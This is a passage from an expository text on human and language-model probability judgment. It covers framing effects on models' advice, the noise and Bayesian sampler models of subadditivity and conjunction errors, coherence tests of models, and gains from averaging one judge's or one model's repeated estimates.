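The reply also doesn't account for Sarah and the horses. A speaker who mentions horses might have a reason to suspect that Sarah dislikes them, which should raise the judged probability, but it fell. Hadjichristidis and colleagues consider a related objection, that "horses or some other types of pets" makes people think of a broader category than "pets" does. They respond that every version stated the same alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which should have made it clear how Sarah felt if the statement was false. People may still have interpreted "pets" more broadly, and Hadjichristidis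 and colleagues accept this as part of their explanation, denying only that students were obediently answering a different question.

An experimenter could test the reply by telling participants that a coin toss had decided which description they would see. The choice of wording would then carry no information, and any remaining difference in their judgments would be a clearer violation of description invariance. The experimenter could also show people both versions and explain that they describe the same event, though many would probably give matching answers to appear consistent.

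### Gain-loss framing in models' advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether language models give different advice when a prompt states the same probability as a gain or as a loss. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. A prompt might say that a treatment has a 60% chance of success, or that it has a 40% chance of not succeeding. Each scenario appeared in gain, loss and neutral versions at four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

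Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of cases, while the other six models did so in 21.6% to 33.4%.

The models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 of 6,644 comparisons. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these account for 92% of changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always less favourable in the loss version. The models also rated the proposed action as riskier in the loss version, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.54 points when the probability of success was 20% and 0.11 points when it was 80%.

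Chance is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers set the temperature to zero, and in a smaller experiment with three of the models they also ran each prompt three times. Recommendations differed substantially more often between the gain and loss versions than between repeated runs of the same version. The smaller experiment also used more conversational prompts, so the effect does not depend on the original templates' exact wording. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

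Information carried by the wording might justify some of the change. A user who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of failing may already be leaning against it, and a human adviser might take that into account. But the researchers generated the prompts from templates, so the wording didn't reflect any real user's opinion, and the study does not show whether the models were responding to an implied opinion or simply to the negative wording.

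The effect, whatever its size, is evidence about the models' advice, not their credences. The prompts stated the probability of success, so the models didn't have to estimate it. Their confidence ratings, which averaged 0.35 points higher in the loss version on a five-point scale, measured confidence in the recommendation rather than in the treatment's success. A model could treat success as 60% likely in both versions and still recommend the treatment in only one, like the people who accepted a one-in-three chance and gambled only to avoid deaths. Researchers could test this by also asking each model how likely the treatment is to succeed after each version. If its answer stayed at 60% while its advice changed, the framing would have affected the choice but not the reported probability.

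## Probability judgment as sampling from memory or simulation

Support theory attributes subadditivity to the evidence people find for each description of an event. Costello and Watts argue that random memory errors could produce it instead. On their account, a person judges how often it rains by recalling past days, counting the rainy ones and dividing by the total. She misremembers some days at random, but together these errors shift her answers in a predictable direction.

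### Misreading memories

Suppose Nora remembers 48 days in a town, and 12 of them were rainy. Each time she checks a memory, she has a 1 in 12 chance of misreading it. On average she recognises 11 of the 12 rainy days and mistakes 3 of the 36 dry days for rainy ones, so she counts 14 rainy days and answers 14/48, or 29%, although only 25% of the days she remembers were rainy. Her answer is too high because she has more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than rainy days to overlook.

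If *p* is the share of her memories that really contain the event, and *d* is the chance of misreading a memory, then

average judgment = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

In this model, noise pulls every average judgment toward 50%, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. If 90% of Nora's memories contained an event, her average judgment would be 83%.

Subadditivity follows from the same formula. Suppose that Nora's other 36 days were mainly sunny, cloudy or foggy, with 12 of each. She judges each of the four kinds of weather to have a probability of about 29%, so her judgments total 117%. When asked how likely it is that a day is not mainly rainy, she correctly counts 33 of the 36 days and adds one rainy day by mistake. Her answer is 34/48, or about 71%, and adding her 29% for rain gives exactly 100%. In general, the judgments of *n* exclusive events that cover every possibility sum on average to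 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*, so the excess is zero for two events and grows by *d* with each additional event.

### Adding imaginary cases

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same average judgments by caution rather than error. They suggest that people recall or imagine a small number of cases but don't fully trust such a small sample. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and knocked it down has a success rate of 100%, but would be foolish to be certain of the next throw.

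In their model, a person combines her sample with a prior, which is an assumption about how common different probabilities are before she considers any cases. The prior is a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter *b*, and its effect is to add *b* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the sample. If *b* is 1, one successful throw leads to a judgment of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three. For a sample of *N* cases from an event with probability *p*,

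average judgment = (*Np* + *b*) / (*N* + 2*b*)

If Nora imagines ten days and *b* is 1, an average of 2.5 days are rainy, so her average answer is 3.5/12, again 29%. Her judgments still sum to 117% for the four kinds of weather and to 100% for rain and no rain.

The two formulas agree for every *p* when *d* = *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), which is 1/12 in this example. The average judgments of simple events therefore can't show whether Nora misreads memories or adjusts sensibly for a small sample. They also can't distinguish ten samples with *b* = 1 from twenty samples with *b* = 2.

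### Where the two models differ

The models differ in how much they predict a person's answers will vary. In the original noise model, Nora goes through all of her memories every time, so only the misreadings change. With *m* memories, the variance of her answers is *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*, whatever the event's probability. In the Bayesian sampler, she draws different cases each time, and the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 2*b*)². With ten memories or ten samples and the same values as before, the standard deviation of her answers is about 9 points for every event under the noise model. Under the sampler, it is 13 points for an event with a probability of 50% and zero for an impossible one.

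*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports that people's repeated judgments vary most near 50%. This counts against the original noise model, but not against a version in which Nora draws ten memories at random and then misreads some of them, because her answers would also vary most near 50%. This pattern alone is weak evidence for either model, since answers have less room to vary near the ends of any scale that stops at 0 and 100.

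A second difference concerns conjunctions, such as "cold and windy". A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but people often judge that it is, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example is again about the outspoken, socially conscious Linda. In some versions, over 80% of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

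The original noise model treats "cold and windy" as just another event, with the same *d*. Nora's average judgment of "cold and windy" can't exceed her average for "cold", but a single judgment can by chance, at most half the time. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rate in the Linda problem to peculiarities of that task, because rates fell to between 10% and 50% when people placed bets or chose among more clearly worded options.

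In later versions of both models, even the average judgment can break the rule. In the noise model, people misread memories more often when judging combined events. In the sampler, they draw fewer samples for combined events, because checking each imagined day for two features takes longer. Suppose the true values in Nora's memory are 25% for "cold" and 20% for "cold and windy". Ten samples for "cold" give an average of 29%, while four samples for "cold and windy" give (0.8 + 1)/6, or 30%. In the noise model, doubling the chance of misreading to 1 in 6 for "cold and windy" also gives 30%.

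Conditional questions distinguish the models better. In the noise model, Nora judges how likely a frosty day is to be icy by counting the frosty days in memory that were also icy, and she may misread either feature. In the sampler, she imagines only frosty days, so the question is no harder than a simple one. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". The noise model predicted that eight combinations of their answers would average zero. Seven did not, and they deviated in the directions the sampler predicted.

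However, the same combinations did not distinguish between the models when 84 students in another experiment judged more weakly related kinds of weather. When Zhu and colleagues fitted every individual answer and allowed large samples, the noise model was the better fit for more of these students. The sampler seems to predict average answers to conditional questions better, but it is unclear which model better describes the variation in a person's answers. Imagined cases probably also resemble each other, because one memory brings up the next, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampler model to such cases.

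### Tests that cancel the noise

Costello and Watts did not rest their case on explaining known biases. They looked for combinations of judgments in which the noise should disappear. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If each judgment contains the same noise, its effects on the two added terms and the two subtracted terms cancel, so the average should be zero even for people who often commit the conjunction fallacy. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland. The average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although 49% of conjunction judgments were fallacious.

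A second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, added expressions that should have one or two units of noise left over. All eight expressions would equal zero if people's judgments were coherent.

| Expression | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| A + (B, not A) − B − (A, not B) | 0 | 3.82 |
| A + (B, not A) − (A or B) | *d* | 25.37 |
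| B + (A, not B) − (A or B) | *d* | 22.51 |
| (A, not B) + (A and B) − A | *d* | 26.50 |
| (B, not A) + (A and B) − B | *d* | 26.23 |
| (A, not B) + (B, not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2*d* | 48.74 |
| (A, not B) + (B, not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 2*d* | 52.72 |

The lower six rows fit the prediction closely. The first two fit less well than Costello and Watts suggest. They report a combined average of −0.01 for these two rows, but it is close to zero only because the two deviations cancel. If all the answers are treated as independent, each row's average is more than three standard errors from zero. Extra noise in "and" and "or" questions could explain the negative average in the first row, provided that the probabilities of A and B usually summed to less than 1.

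A weighted average can produce this cancellation too, so Costello and Watts overstate their case when they also claim that no heuristic could do so unless it contained the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks A has a probability of 10% and B has a probability of 60%. She answers every "and" question with a weighted average of the two parts, giving 80% of the weight to the less likely part, and every "or" question the same way, but with 80% of the weight on the more likely part. She will answer 20% for "A and B", 50% for "A or B", 16% for "A, not B" and 66% for "B, not A". With these answers, the first two expressions in the table are 0, the next four are 26 and the last two are 52.

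Her method violates probability theory, since she judges "A and B" to be twice as likely as A. But it reproduces the results almost exactly. The pattern of zero, one unit and two units holds for any starting probabilities, as long as the weights for "and" and "or" mirror each other. Psychologists had already proposed weighted averages of this kind, though without this constraint on the weights.

Other evidence does count against averaging. An average of two different numbers is always higher than the smaller one, so people who averaged should nearly always commit the conjunction fallacy. Random error could lower the rate but should leave it above one half, and the observed rates were 49% and 46%. The shortfall isn't decisive, because people who round their answers will sometimes produce ties, which don't count as fallacies. Zhu and colleagues also report that several expressions involving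 conditional probabilities were almost always close to zero in earlier studies, as the noise model predicts. An averaging rule for "and" and "or" doesn't explain that.

Both models have trouble explaining the size of the leftover bias. In the first, a *d* of 0.25 means that people misread a quarter of their memories. The sampler produces too little bias with a realistic prior. Zhu and colleagues estimated *b* from how often British texts use phrases such as "fair chance" and what probabilities people attach to them, and obtained 0.27. With that prior, even someone who drew only one sample would have the equivalent of a *d* of 0.18. With *b* = 1, a *d* of 0.25 requires exactly two samples. A person with two samples could only answer 25%, 50% or 75%, but nearly half of the answers in the experiment were not multiples of 5.

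### Effects that symmetric noise cannot produce

Both models predict that judgments shift toward 50% and that the average judgments of a claim and its opposite sum to 1. So they can't explain why people's judgments about whether alcohol or gasoline freezes at a lower temperature summed to less than 1. Costello and Watts list other biases that their model does not address, including neglect of base rates (the general frequencies of events).

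Noise also doesn't explain why equivalent descriptions receive different probabilities. "Hates horses or some other types of pets" describes the same children as "hates some types of pets", so the same memories should count for both and the average judgments should be equal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mentioning an unusual case starts the search for examples in the wrong place, which makes common examples harder to find. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the biased search rather than on the misreading or the prior.

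The most serious objection comes from judgments of the 2020 American presidential election. Shortly before the vote, Huang and others asked 1,451 Americans how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states and combinations of states. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) analyses the answers of 553 of them. For any two states there are four possible combinations of winners, and their probabilities should sum to 100%. Someone who answered 50% to all four would miss by 100 points, but the participants missed by 125 points on average. Noise that pulls judgments toward 50% could hardly produce this, because many participants must have averaged more than 50% across four outcomes, only one of which could happen.

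The same participants' probabilities for Trump and Biden winning a single state added up to totals that differed from 100% by an average of 25 points. That result is less telling because the average ignores whether each total was above or below 100%, and random variation in the answers would produce some of the difference.

Huang and others found that a rival model, which Pothos helped to develop, predicted the judgments better than the Bayesian sampler did. The rival model combines sampling with the quantum mathematics described earlier for question order. It is also more flexible, so it can fit probability judgments for an event and its opposite that don't sum to 1 on average, whereas the Bayesian sampler predicts that they do.

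### Coherence tests on language models

In an early application of these ideas to language models, Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 12 pairs of weather events and 12 pairs of political or social events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union, and asked for the probability of each event and of their combinations. Expressions that combine these estimates and should equal zero deviated from it in the same pattern as people's judgments, with larger deviations where the numbers of added and subtracted terms differed more. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully so. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times, the answers varied most when they were near 50%.

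Zhu and Griffiths favor the Bayesian sampler but acknowledge that their data do not distinguish it from the noise model. The data also do not show that language models sample cases. They point out that a respondent who answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern of deviations from zero as people do. The language models' answers did vary, but a tendency to fall back on middling numbers could have contributed to the pattern. Their repeated answers also vary because the software draws output tokens at random, whereas in the psychological models answers vary because a person happens to remember different cases or misreads them.

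Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 the election questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants. The sum of its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning a state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, and the sum for the four combinations differed by 0.1 points. It committed a conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. It almost never judged a conjunction to be more probable than both of its parts, while people did so in more than a fifth of their judgments.

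GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which makes its near-perfect sums less impressive. The six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its answer about Trump when it answered about Biden, and only had to subtract that number from 100. People also answered these questions in one block, and their sums were still off by 25 points, so GPT-5 was more consistent under comparable conditions. But the experiment doesn't show that it would give matching answers in separate conversations.

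Imannezhad and colleagues found it striking that the average sizes of GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction fallacies (judging "A or B" to be less probable than A alone or B alone) correlated at 0.97 across the 553 runs, compared with 0.03 in people. They suggest that a single mechanism produces both, and note that an early quantum model predicts such a link. A simple explanation is the addition rule, which would also produce this link. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 68% chance in Ohio and 91% in Missouri, which are close to its average answers, and a 70% chance of winning both. The 70% is 2 points above the chance for Ohio alone, which is a conjunction fallacy. If GPT-5 calculates the chance of winning at least one state by the addition rule, it gets 68 + 91 − 70, or 89%. That is 2 points below the chance for Missouri alone, which is a disjunction fallacy of the same size.

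In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked each question in a separate conversation so that the model could not see its earlier answers. The study tested seven recent language models on the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. In one item, a newspaper that may be careful or careless has reported that a textile plant will not close. The records in the prompt imply a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. A model is coherent if its direct answer matches the figure calculated from its own answers to the other questions, even if all of those answers are wrong.

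Potash measured the gap between the two figures in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions appeared in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a language model is coherent apart from random variation in its answers, its gaps will scatter around zero and mostly cancel when averaged over the wordings. A scatter of 0.5 still leaves typical averages of about 0.29, so the calculation subtracts the part that scatter would explain, and the remainder is persistent incoherence.

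| Language model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
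| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's seems to come mostly from unsteady answers, while Gemini's includes contradictions that persisted after rewording. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on 83 cases. Potash asked each version only once, so the "rewording noise" figure also includes any variation that repeating the same wording would have produced.

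Coherence also depended on the task. All seven models were nearly coherent when the problem was short and the prompt supplied every number, as one would expect from systems that can do the calculation. The gaps were much larger when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts, reaching 0.80 for Claude Haiku. Longer reasoning did not help, even when Potash compared different wordings of the same question. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, partly because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

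The persistent gaps mostly pointed in different directions on different items, and Potash takes this as a sign that they come from each model's training rather than a shared heuristic. But a shared pull toward 50% could also produce gaps in both directions. With two possible situations, the Bayesian sampler predicts that the direct answer will on average be higher than the calculated one when the more likely situation is also the one that favours the event, and lower otherwise. For the textile plant, the sampler with ten samples and *b* = 1 gives 33.9% directly and 33.0% by calculation. The noise model with *d* = 1/12 gives 33.9% both ways, because its two judgments for each situation multiply to the share of memories read as containing both the situation and the event, and these shares add up to the direct answer. Comparing the direction of each gap with the sampler's prediction would test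 the sampler on recent systems, but Potash did not attempt this.

### Is *p* a credence?

Under both psychological models, incoherent reports come from a coherent *p*. This complicates the claim in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that coherence is a prerequisite for interpreting a language model's outputs as posterior distributions (probabilities updated on evidence). Nora's four judgments would fail this requirement because they sum to 117%, but anyone who knew her *d* could recover the coherent 25% behind each one.

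In the noise model, *p* is the proportion of Nora's memories that contain rain. She has never calculated it and will rarely report it exactly. It is her credence only if someone can have a credence just by having memories that would give that number if she counted them without mistakes. That seems reasonable for rain, but less so for a single election, because nobody has memories of it happening before.

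Under the Bayesian sampler, Nora's credence could be either of two quantities. One is *p*, the probability in her internal model of the weather, which she could learn only by imagining an unlimited number of days. The other is the estimate she reaches after imagining ten days and adjusting for the small sample. She always reports this estimate accurately, but it changes whenever she imagines different days, whereas *p* is stable and her reports only approximate it. The choice resembles the one about Ruth, whose considerations lasted while her opinions on spending were temporary. The mathematics is the same whichever quantity we call Nora's credence, so fitting the model to her answers can't settle the question.

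A good fit also doesn't show that people have any such *p*. Zhu and colleagues could not observe it, so they estimated three numbers for each pair of weather events when fitting the model and required all the underlying probabilities to follow coherently from them. Coherence was therefore an assumption of the analysis rather than a finding. The averaging rule described earlier gives the same pattern of results without any coherent set of probabilities behind the answers.

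For language models the inference is weaker still. Zhu and Griffiths link next-word prediction to Bayesian inference through de Finetti's theorem, which says that if predictions don't depend on the order of earlier observations, they can always be written as if they came from an unknown underlying probability. Zhu and Griffiths concede that this condition may not strictly hold for the words of a prompt, whose order matters. Even where it holds, the theorem shows only that the predictions can be described using such a probability, not that anything inside the network corresponds to it.

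To find out whether *p* is represented, researchers would need evidence beyond the answers that the model was built to fit. With people, they could control what is remembered. If Nora had learned about the town from 48 cards, 12 of them showing rain, they would know *p* in advance and could check whether changing the cards changed her answers as the formula predicts. With language models, they can examine the activations. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* fits a model to behaviour and then probes activations. A probe can show that the activations contain information about a probability, but not that the language model uses it. Researchers could test whether the language model uses this information by altering the activations that seem to encode the chance of rain. If those activations do represent *p*, the answers about rain, no rain, and rain with wind should all shift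 together.

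## Averaging one judge's own repeated estimates

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, their second answer to a question will draw on partly different knowledge from their first. Averaging the two should then bring them closer to the truth, as averaging different people's answers does. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) retells the best-known example of averaging across people. In 1906, about 800 visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, and their mean guess was 1,197 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. An inner crowd is a set of estimates of the same quantity that all come from one person.

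### Shared error and noise

The error in an estimate has two parts. The shared error, *s*, recurs every time the same judge answers the question. The rest is noise, which is different each time and averages zero in the long run. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from one estimate to the next, then for the average of *n* estimates

expected squared error = *s*² + σ²/*n*

Suppose someone asks Omar what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. The answer is about 32%, and his guesses scatter around 42% with a standard deviation of 10 points. His shared error is 10 points, so a single guess has an expected squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Averaging two guesses reduces it to 150 and averaging ten reduces it to 110, but it stays above 100 however many guesses he averages.

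Lena's guesses scatter as widely as Omar's, but around 28%, so her shared error is −4. If she and Omar make one guess each, the shared error of their average is (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points, and the expected squared error is 9 + 50 = 59. That is far lower than the 150 Omar gets from two guesses of his own, and slightly lower than the 66 Lena would get from two of hers, even though Omar is the worse judge. A second person helps more than a second guess only if the two people's shared errors differ. If Lena's guesses had also centred on 42%, pairing her with Omar would have given 150, the same as asking Omar twice.

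The average of two guesses can be more accurate than the first guess even when the second is worse. If Omar's first guess is 10 points too high, the average will be closer to the truth as long as his second guess is between 30 points too low and 10 points too high.

### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether averaging one person's repeated guesses improves accuracy. They asked eight questions about percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States and the share of its own oil that Saudi Arabia consumes. Participants did not expect to see the questions again, but one group had to make a second, different guess immediately after finishing the list, and another group had to do so three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated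 that adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and that a second guess after three weeks improved it about a third as much.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, publicly registered their analysis plan and then repeated the experiment with 471 Belgian students in the immediate condition and 140 in the delayed one. The table gives the mean squared errors in both studies, as Steegen and colleagues calculated them from the original data. Its last two columns show how far the error of the average fell below the error of the first guess and below the mean of the two guesses' errors.

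| Study and timing | First guess | Second guess | Average | Gain over first guess | Gain over mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% | 15% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% | 22% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% | 10% |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% | 16% |

The replication confirmed that averaging helps, but its evidence on delay is mixed. Waiting three weeks doubled the gain over the first guess in the original study but hardly changed it in the replication, probably because the replication's delayed second guesses were much worse than the first ones. This made the average less accurate and offset the benefit of a more independent guess. The measure in the last column avoids this problem because it depends only on how far apart the two guesses are relative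 to their errors. By that measure, the delay helped in both studies. However, neither study tested that comparison, and Steegen and colleagues recruited their two groups separately, so other differences between the students may have contributed.

Besides waiting, a person can get a more independent second guess by questioning the first. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why it might be, and make a new estimate from that perspective. This increased the gain from averaging, whereas just asking people to answer again gave a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If Omar always assumes that airports are spread across countries the same way air passengers are, that assumption contributes to his shared error. An instruction to doubt his first guess may lead him to drop the assumption. So how much of a person's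 error recurs depends on the context in which she answers again.

### Three guessing competitions

The strongest evidence on how much averaging one person's own estimates can improve accuracy comes from outside the laboratory. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass, with a €100,000 prize for the closest guess. Many people entered more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed all of the nearly 1.2 million guesses.

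The guesses ranged so widely that the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which guessing half the true number is as bad as guessing double. In 2013, a typical first guess was wrong by a factor of nearly six. Averaging a person's first two guesses reduced that factor to a little under five. The results for the other two years were similar.

Further guesses by the same person soon added little accuracy. Depending on the year and on which players were included, the average of ten guesses by one person was as accurate as the average of 1.6 to 2.0 people's first guesses. With an unlimited number of guesses, the equivalent would have been 1.6 to 2.1 people.

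Part of this modest benefit came from learning, since people's later guesses were better than their earlier ones. To remove this effect, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each person's guesses in random order. They divided the error into a bias common to all players, a personal bias that varies between players with variance τ², and noise with variance σ². Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, but averaging guesses from *T* people also reduces the personal bias, bringing the combined variance down to (τ² + σ²)/*T*. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is therefore as accurate as averaging one guess from each of 1 + σ²/τ² people. With learning removed, this number was about 1.5, so the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise.

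Crowds of different people can share errors too. The geometric mean of all the guesses, which is the appropriate average on a logarithmic scale, was 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, even though the 2015 mean combined over 400,000 guesses. Adding more players would not have corrected an error that most of them were making.

In the casinos, averaging clearly helped more when players waited between guesses. When players entered two guesses at the same time, the guesses correlated at more than 0.8 and fell on opposite sides of the true number about 15% of the time. When several weeks separated the guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and they fell on opposite sides more than 25% of the time. Players chose when to return and could talk to each other in between, so time alone may not have caused the whole difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging unlimited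 guesses from one person, with long gaps between them, would be slightly less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

### Does the gain show a graded representation?

Vul and Pashler concluded that people represent what they know as internal probability distributions and answer by sampling from them. On this view, Omar's mind gives some weight to 30% of airports, more to 40% and little to 80%, although he reports only one number. This would support the view that people have credences, because such a distribution amounts to a set of credences about the possible answers. The Bayesian sampler rests on a similar assumption about judgments of probability.

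But a gain from averaging is weak evidence for such a distribution, because people could also produce it by recalling different facts each time. Suppose Omar knows two relevant facts but remembers only one each time he guesses, and one leads him to answer 32% and the other 52%. His guesses then average 42% with a standard deviation of 10 points, exactly as before, and averaging two of them again reduces his expected squared error from 200 to 150. Yet he has no graded representation of the possible percentages, only two facts that each lead to a definite answer.

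Van Dolder and van den Assem cite a finding by Hourihan and Benjamin that people with a smaller working memory span gain more from averaging. They might gain more because they recall fewer facts at a time, or because they draw smaller samples from an internal distribution. A better test would be to teach people a few facts about an unfamiliar country and remind them of one before each guess. If people were recalling facts, their answers should jump between the few values those facts imply.

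People might also hedge. Participants in Vul and Pashler's experiment had to give a different second answer, so someone with a single figure in mind had to move away from it. If she moved up or down at random, the average would on balance be worse than her first guess. But she may have a rough idea which way to move. Suppose Priya's first guesses are 10 points too high on three questions out of four and 10 points too low on the fourth. She knows she tends to guess high, so she always makes her second guess 12 points lower. Her first guesses have a mean squared error of 100, her second guesses 124, and the averages only 76. This matches the pattern in the table, where second guesses were worse than first guesses and the average was better than both, even though Priya has only one figure in mind for each question and a general rule about her own errors.

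The worse second guesses are hard to explain with the sampling account, since two draws from the same distribution should be equally accurate on average. The instruction to give a different answer might explain them in the immediate condition. That explanation is less convincing for guesses made three weeks later, when many participants had presumably forgotten their first answer.

Guesses differed more the longer people waited between them, which counts against hedging as a full explanation. Casino players had little reason to enter the same number twice, so many probably hedged. But if hedging caused most of the variation, their guesses should have differed most when they entered them together and knew exactly which numbers to avoid. The effect of delay also counts against the idea that people have one fixed estimate and make small random errors in reporting it, because those errors should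 be as independent after a minute as after a month. The effect fits both sampling and partial recall, since people who have forgotten how they reached their first answer are more likely to reach the second one differently.

We can also check the sampling account against the size of the gain. If Omar's internal distribution were calibrated, the true answer would behave like one more draw from it. If the distribution has variance *V*, a single guess would then have an expected squared error of 2*V*, and the average of two independent guesses would have 1.5*V*, a gain of 25%. People gained 10% to 15% when they made the second guess immediately and 16% to 22% when they made it three weeks later, by the measure in the last column of the table. If they were sampling, either their guesses were not fully independent or their distributions were too narrow for how wrong they were. A gain of 25% would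 not have proved the sampling account, because Omar also gains exactly 25% by recalling one of two facts.

All of these experiments asked about quantities. A person can also average repeated judgments of how likely something is, but averaging would not remove a systematic error such as Nora's bias toward 50%.

### Repeated answers from language models

We know, rather than infer, that a language model's answers come from a distribution, but the spread of that distribution may be only weakly related to how wrong the answers are.

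Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 30% to 63% of individual answers were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

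They divided the error in each answer into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. For the median model, differences in average error between questions accounted for 90.6% of the variance, so averaging could reduce less than 10% of it. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to only 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced absolute error on a logarithmic scale by 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the errors had been as large but equally likely to be too high or too low on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

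The thirty answers to any given question were independent in the sense that how far one fell from the model's average was practically useless for predicting the next. But that average was wrong, so the same error recurred across all thirty. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this tendency explained only about a sixth of the recurring error.

Neither increasing nor reducing the variation among answers helped much. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the typical spread of answers to a question more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-answer average changed by about 1% at most. After copies of a model saw and discussed each other's answers, the spread fell by 93%, but the recurring error stayed the same.

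These figures suggest small models gain much less from answering again than people do. Averaging two answers from the median model would reduce the table's squared-error measure by about 5% at most, compared with 10% to 22% for people. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the most capable systems.

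Combining different models is like asking another person. In the same study, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers examined was significantly better than a team of copies of the single most accurate model. Models tend to make the same mistakes, and greater diversity does not make up for including less accurate models.

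Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, made a similar comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model the same eight estimation questions 30 times, and also combined ten new answers from each model into a mixed crowd. The table shows results for three of the questions. Each cell gives the average percentage error of individual answers, then the percentage error of their mean.

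| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten answers from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | 135 → 126 | 421 → 403 | 42 → 41 | 110 → 72 |
| Units of blood donated per day | 20 → 9 | 17 → 1 | 65 → 55 | 35 → 16 |
| An online retailer's average share price in 2024 | 18 → 16 | 26 → 26 | 23 → 23 | 17 → 15 |

Gemini's answers about blood donations fell on both sides of the reference figure, so averaging them nearly eliminated the error. Claude's answers about the share price were all too low, and when every answer errs in the same direction, the absolute error of the average is the same as the average absolute error of the individual answers.

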